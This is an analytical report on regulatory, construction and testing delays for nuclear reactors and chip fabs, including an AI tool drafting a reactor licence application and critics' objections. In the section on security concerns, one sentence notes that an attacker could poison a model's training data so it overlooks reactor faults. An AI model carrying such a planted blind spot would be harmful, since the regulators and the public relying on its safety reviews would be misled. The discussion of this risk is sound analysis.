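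The NRC did not expect to meet the deadline. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) lists 28 rules under the order with the NRC's planned dates as of 1 September. For 15 of them, the planned date of the final rule fell after 23 November. They include most of the rules that matter for new reactors:

| Rule | Planned final date |
|---|---|
| Security requirements | 12 January 2027 |
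| Licensing of microreactors | 26 January 2027 |
| Environmental reviews | 8 February 2027 |
| Radiation protection | 17 February 2027 |
| Reactor licensing, oversight and siting | 26 February 2027 |

The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, had already conceded in May that some rules would be late. He blamed the work of processing public comments and an additional review by the White House. The NRC uses AI to sort the comments, but it also has to answer them, and people need time to write them. The NRC allowed 30 to 45 days for comments on most of these rules.

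A delay of two to four months is short compared with the usual five to seven years, and applicants can use the existing rules in the meantime. The reactor licensing rule could save the most time, because it would let developers begin certain site work as soon as the NRC accepts their application (NRC, 2026). At Kemmerer, that would have been almost two years before the permit was issued. Developers would do this work at their own risk, since the NRC could still refuse the permit.

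The proposed microreactor rule would suit factory production, because it would let small reactors with a simple design and no more than ten tonnes of fuel go through a standard licensing process in large numbers. This might eventually matter a lot for an industrial build-out, but each microreactor produces only a few megawatts, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need hundreds.

### Authorization by the Energy Department

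The Department of Energy can authorize some reactors itself. Under its Reactor Pilot Program, companies can build and run test reactors outside the national laboratories without an NRC licence. The department also promises that designs it has approved will get faster NRC review if their developers later apply for a licence. The Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called, can authorize reactors for military use.

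For commercial plants, the main result so far is a rule that the NRC completed on 22 October 2026. It lets applicants support their applications with analyses and test data from the two departments' demonstration reactors. Applicants must still meet all of the NRC's requirements, and they must identify any differences between the test reactor and the commercial plant that could affect safety, such as a new site with a higher risk of earthquakes (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026).

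This route could help most with new designs, where the NRC has little operating experience. Running a test reactor can resolve questions that would otherwise take the staff months of argument over computer models. However, someone has to build the reactor first, and data on how materials age under radiation accumulate only as fast as it runs.

### The Everstar test

In March 2026 the Energy Department announced that an AI tool had written part of a reactor licence application. The tool, Gordian, comes from the start-up Everstar and runs on Microsoft's cloud. The Idaho and Argonne national laboratories took part in the project.

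The team started with a preliminary safety analysis for a generic high-temperature gas reactor, written in the format that the Department of Energy uses for its own authorizations. Gordian converted it into the equivalent 208 pages of an NRC application. This took one day, whereas a team of people typically needs four to six weeks (Department of Energy, 2026). Gordian also listed information that the NRC would require but that was missing from the original document.

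An expert then checked the text for accuracy, consistency, missing information, grammar and structure, and judged it to be of good quality. The department has not published the expert's detailed findings or an error rate. Both the department, which promotes AI for nuclear licensing, and Everstar, which sells the tool, have an interest in a good result. The team's next steps are an AI reviewer that compares documents with NRC guidance, and a scoring system to show how far people can trust the output.

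The saving is large, but the 208-page document would make up only about 1.5% of an application as long as TerraPower's, which had 14,000 pages. If every section of that length normally took as long as this one, one team would need five to eight years to write the whole application, and ten teams would need six to nine months. AI could reduce that to days of writing, plus however long the checking takes.

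The task was also one of the easier ones, because engineers had already analysed the reactor's safety and Gordian only had to reorganize their results for a different regulator. It did not have to work out, for example, how the reactor would behave if a pipe broke, or defend the answer to the NRC's staff. The design was generic, so the document could not cover the earthquake risk, flood risk and neighbours of a real site.

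Writing an application faster shortens the time before it is submitted more than it shortens the review. AI could also speed up the review if the NRC's staff used it to find gaps and check calculations. The department cites a study by its National Reactor Innovation Center suggesting that AI could cut both writing time and review cycles by as much as 50%. If AI had halved Kemmerer's entire 23 months of licensing, the plant would be due after about six years instead of seven.

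### Objections to AI-written safety documents

Guerra and Khlaaf, both specialists in the safety of critical systems, oppose using generative AI for this work. They mainly argue that the documents are a by-product of licensing, which is meant to make a company learn how its plant could fail and show that it can control the risks. Its engineers gain much of that understanding by working through the analysis themselves. If an AI writes the documents, they may be good, but the company's staff may not understand their reactor.

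In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, several minor equipment failures combined in a way the operators had not trained for. They misread the situation and shut off the emergency cooling that would have protected the reactor, and part of the core melted.

The report also argues that language models make mistakes that are hard to spot. A licensing document can be fluent, follow the right format and still misstate a dose limit or leave out a way a pump could fail. Reviewers tend to trust the output of automated systems, so expert review is less of a safeguard than it seems. Guerra and Khlaaf think a careful check could take longer than writing the document without AI.

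Some of their evidence is out of date. They cite a 2024 test in which leading models answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly, and a METR study in which AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers 19% slower. Models have improved a lot since then, and METR now thinks that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The accuracy objection will probably keep weakening. The argument about understanding does not depend on accuracy, and it may get stronger as models improve, because engineers will have less reason to do the analysis themselves.

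If the developer uses an AI model to write the safety analysis and the NRC uses the same or a similar model to check it, both could miss the same flaw. The AI reviewer planned after the Everstar test would be more reassuring if it worked differently from the tool that wrote the document.

Using AI in licensing also raises security concerns. An AI company that handles licensing documents may receive confidential details of reactor designs and fuel production, which could help someone trying to build a weapon. An attacker could also tamper with a model's training data so that it overlooks certain faults.

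Finally, Guerra and Khlaaf object to the political pressure behind the reforms. They regard the 18-month limit as arbitrary because it applies to every design, including those with no safety record. They also criticize the order for attacking two principles of radiation protection. The first, the linear no-threshold model, assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, so even a tiny dose carries some risk. The second is that operators should keep doses as low as they reasonably can. The order calls for "science-based" limits instead, but Guerra and Khlaaf say international scientific bodies have repeatedly reviewed the model and kept it.

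Nieh told reporters in May 2026, "We are not rushing our work," and said that the NRC had been developing much of the technical basis for more than a decade. The NRC also maintains that its new hearing rules leave the safety standards unchanged. That is a good answer on hearings and timetables, but it doesn't cover the radiation rule, which could change the standards themselves.

Supporters of AI in licensing mostly reply that people remain in charge. The Energy Department says that in its approach, experts design, AI accelerates and experts validate. Levesque argues that speed follows from good preparation, and that a developer focused on safety and rigour "shouldn't have to worry about expediting the regulator". TerraPower's experience partly supports this, since the NRC said the company's prompt answers helped it finish its review early. But TerraPower's engineers had spent years on their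 application and could answer questions about it. Critics doubt that a company could do the same with an application that AI had written in a week.

A serious accident could cause delays far longer than the time that faster licensing saves. By May 2012, after the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, Japanese operators had shut down every reactor in the country, including many that the tsunami had not touched. AI companies that relied on fifty copies of one reactor would face a similar risk, because a dangerous flaw in one could force the NRC to shut them all down.

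## Building a chip factory in the United States and in Taiwan

AI companies need advanced chips as well as electricity. These chips come from fabs, factories where machines print circuits onto thin silicon discs called wafers. Taiwan has over 90% of the world's capacity to make advanced chips. A new fab for them costs more than $20 billion and usually takes two to four years to build. Construction is the longest delay in the chip production loop, in which better AI leads to more chips.

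TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and reached volume production there in late 2024. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said the project took at least twice as long as it would have in Taiwan, according to Reuters' *TSMC’s US plant unlikely to get latest chip technology ahead of Taiwan*. Wei partly blamed permits, which explain some of the difference, but American projects lose more time after construction starts than before it.

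### From empty land to the first wafers

The company first needs a suitable site. A modern fab uses about five million gallons of water a day and as much electricity as 50,000 homes. Small vibrations disturb its machines, so it has to be some distance from motorways, railways and airports. While engineers work on the design, the company applies for permits.

In a July 2025 letter to the air regulator in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, TSMC described how it builds a fab. EPA (2025) published the letter with its reply. In the first stage, builders put up the shell, which is the foundations, steel frame and outer walls. In the second, they install the pipes, the wiring and the cleanroom, a hall where the air is filtered because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. In the third, they prepare the connections for each machine, which is called a tool.

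Before the tools arrive, engineers check that the temperature, pressure and humidity in the cleanroom stay stable, according to Tom's Hardware. Shipping one of ASML's most advanced machines for printing circuits takes 40 freight containers, three cargo planes and 20 trucks. Once the tools are in place, engineers run the first wafers and adjust the process until enough of the chips work.

A large fab typically takes 30 to 40 million hours of work to build, according to a talk by Herbert Blaschitz reported by Semiconductor Digest. Blaschitz is an executive at Exyte, an engineering company that has helped build almost 300 fabs. He said a large fab has about 2,000 tools with some 50 connections each, or about 100,000 connections.

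### Construction times since 1990

The best data on how long it takes to build a chip factory, or fab, come from *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a CSET policy brief. It covers 635 fabs from an industry database, all built on new sites, that started construction in 1990 or later and production by the end of 2020. For each fab, VerWey counted the days from the start of construction to the start of production.

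The worldwide mean was 682 days. Japan was fastest at 584 days, followed by South Korea at 620 and Taiwan at 654. The mean for the Americas, where most fabs are in the United States, was 736 days, and only Southeast Asia was slower.

Companies have become slower at building fabs in the United States. In the 1990s, they took an average of 665 days, about as long as in the rest of the world. By the 2010s, they took an average of 918 days.

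| | Mean days from construction to production, 2010s | New fabs, 1990s | New fabs, 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 918 | 55 | 22 |
| China | 675 | 14 | 95 |
| Taiwan | 642 | 27 | 27 |

With only 22 American fabs in the last decade, a few very slow projects could have raised the mean a lot. The data also exclude extensions to existing fabs, which companies such as TSMC and Samsung often build. Many of the large, advanced fabs in China belong to foreign companies, so China's speed partly reflects how fast Korean and Taiwanese companies build there.

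VerWey attributes part of the American slowdown to permits. But the 918-day count starts when construction does, so it excludes the wait for permission to build. Permits can have added to it only where builders needed further approvals after construction began. Most of the nine-month gap with Taiwan probably has other causes.

Lack of practice is a likely cause of slower fab construction in the United States. American builders became slower as they built fewer fabs. In China, construction time fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s as the number of new fabs grew. Slow construction could also reduce the number of fabs built, since companies prefer to build where construction is fast.

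### Exyte's timetable

Blaschitz presented a much larger gap, 38 months to build a fab in the United States and 19 in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives the breakdown.

| | Permits and design | Construction starts in | Construction takes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14–20 months | Month 14 | 24 months | 38 months |
| Europe | 10–18 months | Month 10 | 24 months | 34 months |
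| Singapore and Malaysia | 7–15 months | Month 7 | 16 months | 23 months |
| Taiwan | 6–13 months | Month 6 | 13 months | 19 months |

Exyte counts from the start of design and permitting until the fab can start making wafers. VerWey counts from the start of construction. Exyte's figures for construction alone are 24 months in the United States and 13 in Taiwan, compared with VerWey's 30 and 21 for the 2010s. VerWey's are still longer, presumably because a fab that can start making wafers may need several more months to reach production. Exyte's figures are also round numbers from one builder, while VerWey's are averages of past projects.

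The two sources nevertheless give fairly similar figures for how much longer construction takes in the United States than in Taiwan, with a gap of 11 months in Exyte's data and 9 months in VerWey's.

In Exyte's table, permits and design before construction account for 8 months of the 19-month difference, or about 40%, and construction accounts for the other 11. An American project that got through permits and design as fast as a Taiwanese one would take 30 months. If it matched only the Taiwanese construction time, it would take 27.

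### Local, state and federal permits

In Taiwan, TSMC and its suppliers build in dedicated industrial zones, where they generally need one permit from a central authority. In Arizona, they need thousands of approvals from the city, county, state and federal governments, according to Goodman's New York Times article *18,000 reasons it's so hard to build a chip factory in America*. Arizona officials made TSMC check the site for desert tortoises, and Phoenix required it to replant protected desert plants. Local authorities also apply building and fire codes, and may have to change the zoning of the land.

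States and local governments issue most environmental permits, including those required by federal law. The EPA issues less than 5% of them, according to *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*, an article from the think tank CSIS. A fab needs permits for its air emissions, wastewater and hazardous waste.

The air permit often takes the longest. A 2017 White House report found that it could take 12 to 18 months for some large projects. ADEQ, Arizona's environmental regulator, cites an older study in which American air permits took 7 to 19 months. Taiwanese law sets a maximum time for some approvals. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that permitting takes about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan, which roughly matches Exyte's figures.

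In its July 2025 letter, TSMC asked whether it could build the shell of a new fab before getting an air permit, since an empty building emits nothing. The county referred the question to the EPA, which agreed on 2 September. TSMC builds at its own risk, because the county can still refuse the permit or require it to rebuild part of the structure. But if the shell and the permit each take a year, the two now overlap, and the permit may no longer delay the fab's completion.

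In May 2026 the EPA proposed to let all developers build the non-emitting parts of a facility before they get a New Source Review (NSR) permit (EPA (2026)). Jenner & Block's *EPA Proposes New Definition of “Begin Actual Construction” for NSR Permitting* (2026) explains that existing guidance was unclear and that states had interpreted it differently.

Fabs can also need new air permits after they open, because manufacturers keep changing their tools and processes. Intel avoided this at a fab in Oregon with a flexible permit that capped the plant's total emissions. Under that permit, Intel made 150 to 200 changes that would otherwise have needed federal review, and saved hundreds of working days.

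### The 2024 exemption

Federal subsidies brought another review. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offered $39 billion to companies that built, expanded or modernized fabs in the United States. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major project before funding it. According to Senator Mark Kelly's *Building Chips in America Act Summary* (2023), this requirement applied even to fabs that already had their environmental permits and were under construction.

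The environmental review could have been long. CSIS's *Implementing CHIPS* describes three levels of review. Agencies can exempt types of project that rarely do much harm, but fabs did not qualify. Other projects get an environmental assessment, and if that finds a significant effect, the agency writes a full environmental impact statement. Those statements took an average of 4.5 years between 2010 and 2018. That average covers all kinds of federal projects, so it is a poor guide to how long a fab's statement would take, but it explains why chip companies were worried.

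Congress removed most of this problem in October 2024. Under U.S. Congress' *Building Chips in America Act of 2023* (2024), a subsidy no longer triggers the review if the project meets any one of three conditions:

- work began by the end of 2024
- the subsidy is a loan or a loan guarantee
- grants cover no more than 10% of the project's cost

The law also exempts subsidized expansions beside an existing plant, provided they do not more than double the developed area or the supporting infrastructure. Federal reviews required for reasons other than the subsidies still apply, as do air permits, water permits and local codes. The law therefore spared chip companies a delay that the subsidies had created, but it did little to close the older gap with Taiwan. It was already in force when Exyte's 38-month figure was published.

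### TSMC's first fab in Arizona

The early dates for TSMC's first fab come from Fortune (2020) and Fortune (2021), and the date construction started comes from Fierce Sensors' *TSMC's Arizona plant delayed into 2025 amid worker shortage*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | TSMC announces the fab |
| December 2020 | Taiwan's government approves the investment |
| April 2021 | Construction starts |
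| December 2022 | TSMC brings in the first tools and plans production for 2024 |
| July 2023 | TSMC postpones production to 2025 |
| Late 2024 | Volume production starts |

TSMC started construction eleven months after the announcement, having spent seven of those months waiting for approval from Taiwan. The first tools arrived 20 months after construction began, and volume production followed about two years later. The project took roughly 43 months from the start of construction, compared with VerWey's American average of 30.

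Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told investors that the company postponed production in 2023 because too few workers in Arizona had the skills to install equipment in a fab. TSMC brought in more than 500 experienced workers from Taiwan. Local unions asked the immigration authorities to block their visas, and TSMC settled the dispute by promising to give preference to Americans. Despite the postponement, production started in late 2024, close to the original plan.

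The original plan for Arizona was already slow, so the postponement does not explain why building there took longer than in Taiwan. In January 2025, Wei said that "every step requires a permit" and that even after approval the work took at least twice as long as in Taiwan, TechSpot reported. Lee, reporting on the same speech for Reuters, wrote that Wei also cited a shortage of skilled workers, gaps in the supply chain and a lack of rules for building chip plants. TSMC paid $35 million for experts who worked with local officials to write 18,000 such rules.

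Much of that work should not need repeating for later fabs. Some mistakes that TSMC's staff and contractors made because they were new to the country should not recur either. United Integrated Services, a Taiwanese company that builds for TSMC, underestimated the wait for permits and how detailed its drawings had to be, the head of its American branch told Nikkei Asia (*Inside the US chip revolution unfolding in Arizona*). David Amiri, a former Phoenix fire inspector who worked for TSMC, told Goodman that managers copied their Taiwanese design and ignored a warning that it needed more sprinklers. An inspector for TSMC's insurer later made the company fix the problem.

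Steven Zylstra, who heads the trade association for Arizona's technology companies, thinks the permitting problem is overstated. He points out in *My View* that Intel and others have expanded many times in Arizona without chronic delays, and that local governments now have special teams for chip permits. Zylstra's job is to promote the state, but Intel's record does suggest that TSMC's inexperience was part of the problem. Inexperience can't have been the whole problem, because Exyte's figures are for American fabs in general.

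### TSMC's later fabs

By December 2022, TSMC had started building its second Arizona fab and planned to begin production there in 2026 (TSMC, 2022). It later delayed production to 2028, then in January 2026 moved it up to the second half of 2027. Wei said that American customers had asked for the chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026).

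The structure was complete in 2025, but *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that the tools would arrive only in the last quarter of 2026. Permits probably did not cause such a long pause in a finished building. TSMC was willing to speed up when customers pressed it, which suggests that it had not been going as fast as it could. The company usually adds capacity when it has orders to fill, and for several years it could fill them from Taiwan.

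A permit clearly set the starting date for the third fab. TSMC broke ground in April 2025, within hours of receiving it, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit*. Chen expects the first tools in September 2027, 29 months after groundbreaking, compared with 20 months for the first fab. TSMC has reportedly been trying to cut construction in Arizona to two years (TrendForce), but these dates do not yet show construction getting faster.

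TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026 and gave no date for production. Its plans there now total $265 billion, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

Finished wafers also need packaging, in which another plant cuts them into chips and connects the chips to memory and other parts. TSMC has been sending early chips from Arizona to Taiwan for this. Amkor, a packaging company, planned a plant near Phoenix in late 2023, and the city of Peoria approved an agreement in February 2024. Amkor then doubled the planned building's height and more than quadrupled its size. Residents packed council meetings and threatened to sue, so the mayor arranged a more remote site, where Amkor broke ground in late 2025. Faster permitting would not have helped much, because the residents objected to the plant itself.

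### Micron in New York

In 2022, Micron, an American memory chip maker, announced four fabs in Clay, New York. The first has been delayed by about two years, according to the Central New York Business Journal.

| | Construction starts | Construction ends | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier schedule | Late 2025 | Second quarter of 2028 | About 2.5 years |
| Schedule of November 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2030 | About 4.25 years |

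Two of the nine quarters of delay to the end date came from a later start, and the other seven came from a longer construction period. Micron said it had updated its dates based on how long other companies were taking to build fabs on new American sites (Construction Dive). The county executive blamed longer construction cycles and a labour shortage (Construction Kenya).

Tom's Hardware (2025) gives a different version, in which Micron starts construction in late 2026 and finishes the building in 2028. The late start would then account for closer to half of the delay. But Micron was already excavating by May 2026 (Micron (2026)) and later poured the first concrete ahead of schedule, according to Senator Chuck Schumer. This fits the first version better. In both versions, the fab opens around 2030, about eight years after the announcement.

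Permits probably mattered more before construction. The final environmental impact statement came out on 7 November 2025, about three years after Micron announced the project (Cleanroom Technology's *Construction delayed for $100bn semiconductor fabrication plant in New York*). The 2024 law did not exempt Micron from this review, even though Micron's federal grant of $6.44 billion (NIST) is only about 4% of the $150 billion it expected to spend on the projects involved. A subsidy is only one possible trigger for a review, and a large new site may have others.

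Weak demand is a poor explanation for this delay. When Micron announced the new dates, it had already sold its entire 2026 output of high-bandwidth memory, the kind AI chips use, according to TrendForce's *Micron’s New York Megafabs Reportedly Face 2–3 Year Delay* (2025). Micron responded by speeding up a second fab in Idaho, where it already had a plant, and moving some of its federal subsidy there. A site that already has workers, suppliers and permits is more useful than a new one to a company that wants more chips soon.

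### Permits, labour and working hours

Neither Exyte nor VerWey measures the time spent on permits separately. American projects take eight months longer than Taiwanese ones before construction, partly because their design drawings have to be much more detailed. They take another eleven months longer during construction, and some of that time goes into inspections and further approvals. Permits therefore probably account for between a third and a half of the total gap.

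European fab projects get through permits and design four months faster than American ones, but construction takes the same 24 months. Taiwanese builders work around the clock and build more fabs than either European or American builders, who do not work around the clock.

Working hours could explain much of the difference in construction time. If a fab needs 35 million hours of work and each person works 170 hours a month, finishing in 24 months takes an average of about 8,600 workers, and finishing in 13 months takes about 15,800. Taiwanese builders can fit more people onto the same site with night shifts, and they probably need fewer hours in total because they do this work constantly. Blaschitz named experience and suppliers as main reasons for their speed, and said that Taiwanese drawings leave out half the details found on Western ones because the builders don't need them.

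An American company could pay for night shifts, but it would have to find the workers. TSMC had more than 10,000 construction workers on its Arizona project and already had trouble finding enough people to install its tools. Supplies are also harder to get in Arizona. Patel and colleagues report that TSMC can get almost anything it needs within an hour in Taiwan, while most of the companies that supply its raw materials have no plant in Arizona.

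For AI, the Taiwanese timetable may matter more than the American one, because TSMC still has over 90% of its capacity in Taiwan. If AI companies suddenly wanted many more chips, TSMC could build its next fabs there. By Exyte's figures, instant permits and designs would cut a Taiwanese project from 19 months to 13. That is still longer than a one-year intelligence explosion, and the fab would only then be ready to start its first wafers.

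## Qualifying chips, factory tools and nuclear parts

A finished fab can't supply anyone until its engineers have shown that the tools, the manufacturing process and the chips all meet specification. Large customers then run their own tests. Equipment and fuel for nuclear plants go through similar checks.

Buyers insist on tests because one bad part can ruin the whole product it goes into. An AI chip package may hold eight stacks of memory bonded beside the processor, and replacing a stack after bonding is rarely practical. If each stack has a 1% chance of failing, about 8% of packages will have at least one failure. Failures also interrupt training runs that use thousands of chips. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia chips, and faults in this type of memory caused 72 of them.

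### The 1,000-hour hot test

Chips have to last for years, but manufacturers cannot wait that long to test them. Engineers therefore run them hotter than normal, which speeds up most kinds of ageing. The usual tests come from JEDEC, an industry body that sets standards for electronics. Its *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2022), known as JESD47, sets out baseline tests for new products and for products whose manufacturing process is changing.

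In the hot operating test, the manufacturer runs 77 chips from each of three production lots for 1,000 hours, about six weeks. All 231 have to survive, as Chen explained to a NASA workshop in *Statistical Interpretation of Life Test* (2023). The chipmaker MPS gives the usual temperature as 125 °C in *Automotive Electronics Reliability Testing Starts and Ends with the Mission Profile* (2022).

To translate those hours into years of ordinary use, engineers multiply them by the Arrhenius acceleration factor:

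AF = exp[(Ea/k)(1/Tuse − 1/Ttest)]

Tuse and Ttest are the temperatures in use and in the test, in kelvin. Boltzmann's constant, k, is 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. Ea is the activation energy, roughly the energy barrier atoms must cross for the damage to happen. The speed of such a process at temperature T is proportional to exp(−Ea/kT), so the factor is its speed in the test divided by its speed in use.

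For a chip that runs at 55 °C (328 K) and is tested at 125 °C (398 K), an activation energy of 0.7 eV gives an acceleration factor of about 78. The 1,000-hour test is then equivalent to about 78,000 hours of normal use, or nearly nine years. But the factor depends heavily on the activation energy, which differs between kinds of failure.

| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | What 1,000 hours stand for |
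|---|---|---|
| 0.3 eV | 6.5 | 9 months |
| 0.7 eV | 78 | 8.9 years |
| 1.0 eV | About 500 | 57 years |

A chip could therefore pass and still fail after a year because of a process with a low activation energy. Chen points out that, by JESD47's own terms, passing does not necessarily show that a chip will last as long as a particular use requires.

The test also puts a limit on random failures. If chips fail at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance that *n* of them all survive *T* hours is exp(−λ*nT*). Setting this chance to 10% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 90% confidence:

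λ = −ln(0.1)/(*nT*)

Testing 231 chips for 1,000 hours gives an upper limit of one failure per 100,000 chip-hours at 125 °C. At 55 °C, where the failure rate is 78 times lower, the limit is one per 7.8 million chip-hours, or about 0.11% of the chips each year. An operator with 100,000 chips could expect at most about 110 such failures a year, and probably fewer.

### Ways to shorten a life test

That formula depends only on the product *nT*, so a manufacturer can shorten the test by using more chips. Running 2,310 chips for 100 hours gives the same limit on random failures in four days instead of six weeks. At $30,000 each, those chips would be worth about $70 million, which an AI company in a hurry could afford.

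Testing more chips does not help detect wear-out, in which every part fails once it is old enough. Suppose a metal wire in the chip slowly thins and breaks after five years of ordinary use. A 100-hour test with an acceleration factor of 78 simulates less than eleven months of that use, so every chip would pass, whether the manufacturer tested two thousand or two million.

Harsher stress can shorten wear-out tests. At 150 °C, the acceleration factor for an activation energy of 0.7 eV rises to about 260, so 300 hours of testing cover the same nine years of use. Harsher conditions have already shortened humidity tests. For parts that absorb moisture quickly, 96 hours at 130 °C are equivalent to at least 1,000 hours at 85 °C, according to JEDEC's *Highly Accelerated Temperature and Humidity Stress Test (HAST)*.

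A very hot test can cause damage that would never occur in use, for instance by softening the plastic around the chip. It can also make some transistors look more durable than they are, because fast-moving electrons do more damage to those transistors when the chip is cool.

A third way is to understand the failure better. Engineers can build test structures, such as a long thin wire, and measure how their resistance drifts at several temperatures. If they know how the drift leads to a break, they don't have to wait for the break. JEDEC has a standard, JESD94, for choosing tests based on knowledge of the failure and the intended use. An older edition of JESD47 hosted by Designer's Guide lists JESD94 among its references. An automated AI research system could probably help a lot here, since much of the work is modelling.

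Buyers can also require less testing. If AI progress made chips obsolete after two years, a test of about 226 hours at 125 °C would cover their whole working life, assuming an activation energy of 0.7 eV.

The hardest failures to catch are unforeseen ones that appear only with time. Engineers cannot know which stress would speed up such a failure, or what activation energy to put in the formula. In 2008 Nvidia set aside $196 million because some of its laptop graphics chips were failing in use at unusually high rates, which it blamed on a weak combination of chip and packaging materials. The damage built up as the laptops heated and cooled, which a test at constant temperature would not reproduce. Engineers now test for this, but a new material could fail in some other way.

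### Installing a lithography machine

A fab needs working tools before it can make chips to test. The most complex are ASML's lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The newest type, High-NA EUV, gathers light from a wider angle and prints finer details. Intel was its first customer.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | Intel receives the first machine, a development model |
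| April 2024 | Assembly is complete and calibration starts |
| Third quarter of 2024 | A machine of this model exposes its first wafer |
| July 2025 | ASML has shipped its first production model |
| December 2025 | Intel finishes acceptance tests on a production model |
| July 2026 | ASML announces that Intel has qualified the machines for some layers of a high-volume product |

The delivery date comes from All About Industries' *High-NA-EUV facility set up in 5 months*, and the date of the first wafer from Wccftech's *The Future Of EUV*. Assembly required 250 engineers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever*.

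In an acceptance test, the customer checks that the machine meets its contract under factory-like conditions. The production model has to print 175 wafers an hour and align each layer with the one below to within 0.7 nanometres, according to Bits&Chips' *Intel begins acceptance testing of ASML's EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner*. Van Gerven (2025), in *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner*, thought the machine that ASML shipped by July 2025 was almost certainly Intel's. If so, installation and acceptance took about five months. But Bits&Chips later reported that SK Hynix was the first to start installing this model, so Intel may have taken less time.

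A machine that passes its acceptance test must still be shown to run reliably day after day. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said this typically takes 12 to 18 months from the first shipment of production tools (van Gerven, 2025, *Shipment of ASML’s high-NA tools to start “within a few months”*). In February 2026, van Gerven expected chipmakers to need another two to three years to reach high-volume production (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML’s high-NA EUV tech shifts from R&D to production qualification phase*).

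Intel reached limited use of the new machines in high-volume production in five months. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* describes them as an option for selected layers of Intel's 18A process. Adding a machine to a process that Intel already runs is presumably much easier than developing a new process around it. By September the machines had processed over a million wafers, including those used for tests and research (ASML, 2026). Ten systems were running at four customers, and wider use now depends more on cost than on how well they print, according to *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* (Huang, 2026).

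ASML has also reduced the testing it does before shipping. It used to assemble each new development machine in the Netherlands, check that it worked, take it apart and ship it. For Intel's first High-NA EUV machine, it tested the modules separately and sent them straight to Oregon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel completes assembly of first commercial High-NA EUV chipmaking tool*. In 2021, when demand exceeded its capacity, ASML shipped some systems before finishing its factory tests and left the final tests until the systems were at the customer's site.

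ASML now wants to drop some tests altogether. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the company could reduce its testing protocol without losing quality and that "customers are open to that" (The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*). So some of the testing time is optional, and ASML and its customers will cut it when machines are scarce enough.

### Trial production and yield

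At TSMC's first Arizona fab, engineers began running trial wafers in April 2024, about 16 months after the first tools arrived, and volume production started six to eight months later. TSMC had already done most of the difficult learning by running the same process in Taiwan. A new process takes longer. TSMC needed about a year to move its 5-nanometre generation from trial to volume production.

Yield is the share of chips that work. In the simplest model, defects fall at random on the wafer, and the yield is exp(−*AD*), where *A* is the area of the chip and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. Large AI chips therefore lose the largest share to defects. A chip of 8 square centimetres has a yield of 20% at 0.2 defects per square centimetre, and 45% at 0.1. Halving the defects would more than double the number of working chips from the same factory, without any construction.

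Raising the yield takes time because an advanced wafer spends roughly three months in the factory. An engineer who changes an early step may have to wait that long to see whether more chips work, which allows only about four full rounds of learning a year. Fabs avoid some of this delay by testing many changes at once on different wafers and by running wafers through only a few steps. An AI system that chose better experiments would need fewer rounds, but each full round would still last as long as it takes to process the wafers.

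### Memory for AI chips

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips, often eight or twelve high, that sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it, and each has to qualify its product with Nvidia.

A memory supplier first runs its own reliability tests and then sends samples to the customer for final verification, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly to Deliver HBM4 Samples to NVIDIA This Month* (2025). Nvidia tests the memory by itself before testing it in a complete package. The tests cover heat, humidity and impact, according to TweakTown's *SK hynix makes 'significant' progress in NVIDIA's extensive HBM4 tests*.

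| Memory | Samples | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix HBM3E | August 2023 | Mass production in March 2024 | 7 months |
| Samsung HBM3E, 12 layers | February 2024 | Reported pass in September 2025 | 19 months |
| Samsung HBM4 | November 2025 | Reported pass in January 2026 | About 2 months |
| Samsung HBM4E, 12 layers | May 2026 | Reported pass in late September 2026 | About 4 months |

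The SK Hynix dates come from TweakTown's *SK hynix supplies 'early' HBM4 samples*. Reuters' *Samsung Qualifies to Ship HBM4 Chips to Nvidia, AMD* (2026) reports that Samsung's HBM4 passed qualification. The two-month figure understates how long this took, because Samsung had sent Nvidia engineering samples earlier.

Samsung's HBM3E took so long to qualify mainly because it was not good enough. It ran too hot and too few stacks worked, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Secures Major Client, Restores Prestige in Both Memory and Non-Memory Sectors*. It reportedly failed Nvidia's validation for the third time in June 2025, and Samsung aimed for a retest in September (TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Stumbles Again on NVIDIA’s 12-Hi HBM3E Validation* (2025)). It passed only after Samsung redesigned the memory chips inside the stack. According to TrendForce, HBM4 passed without a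 redesign, which is probably why it qualified so much faster.

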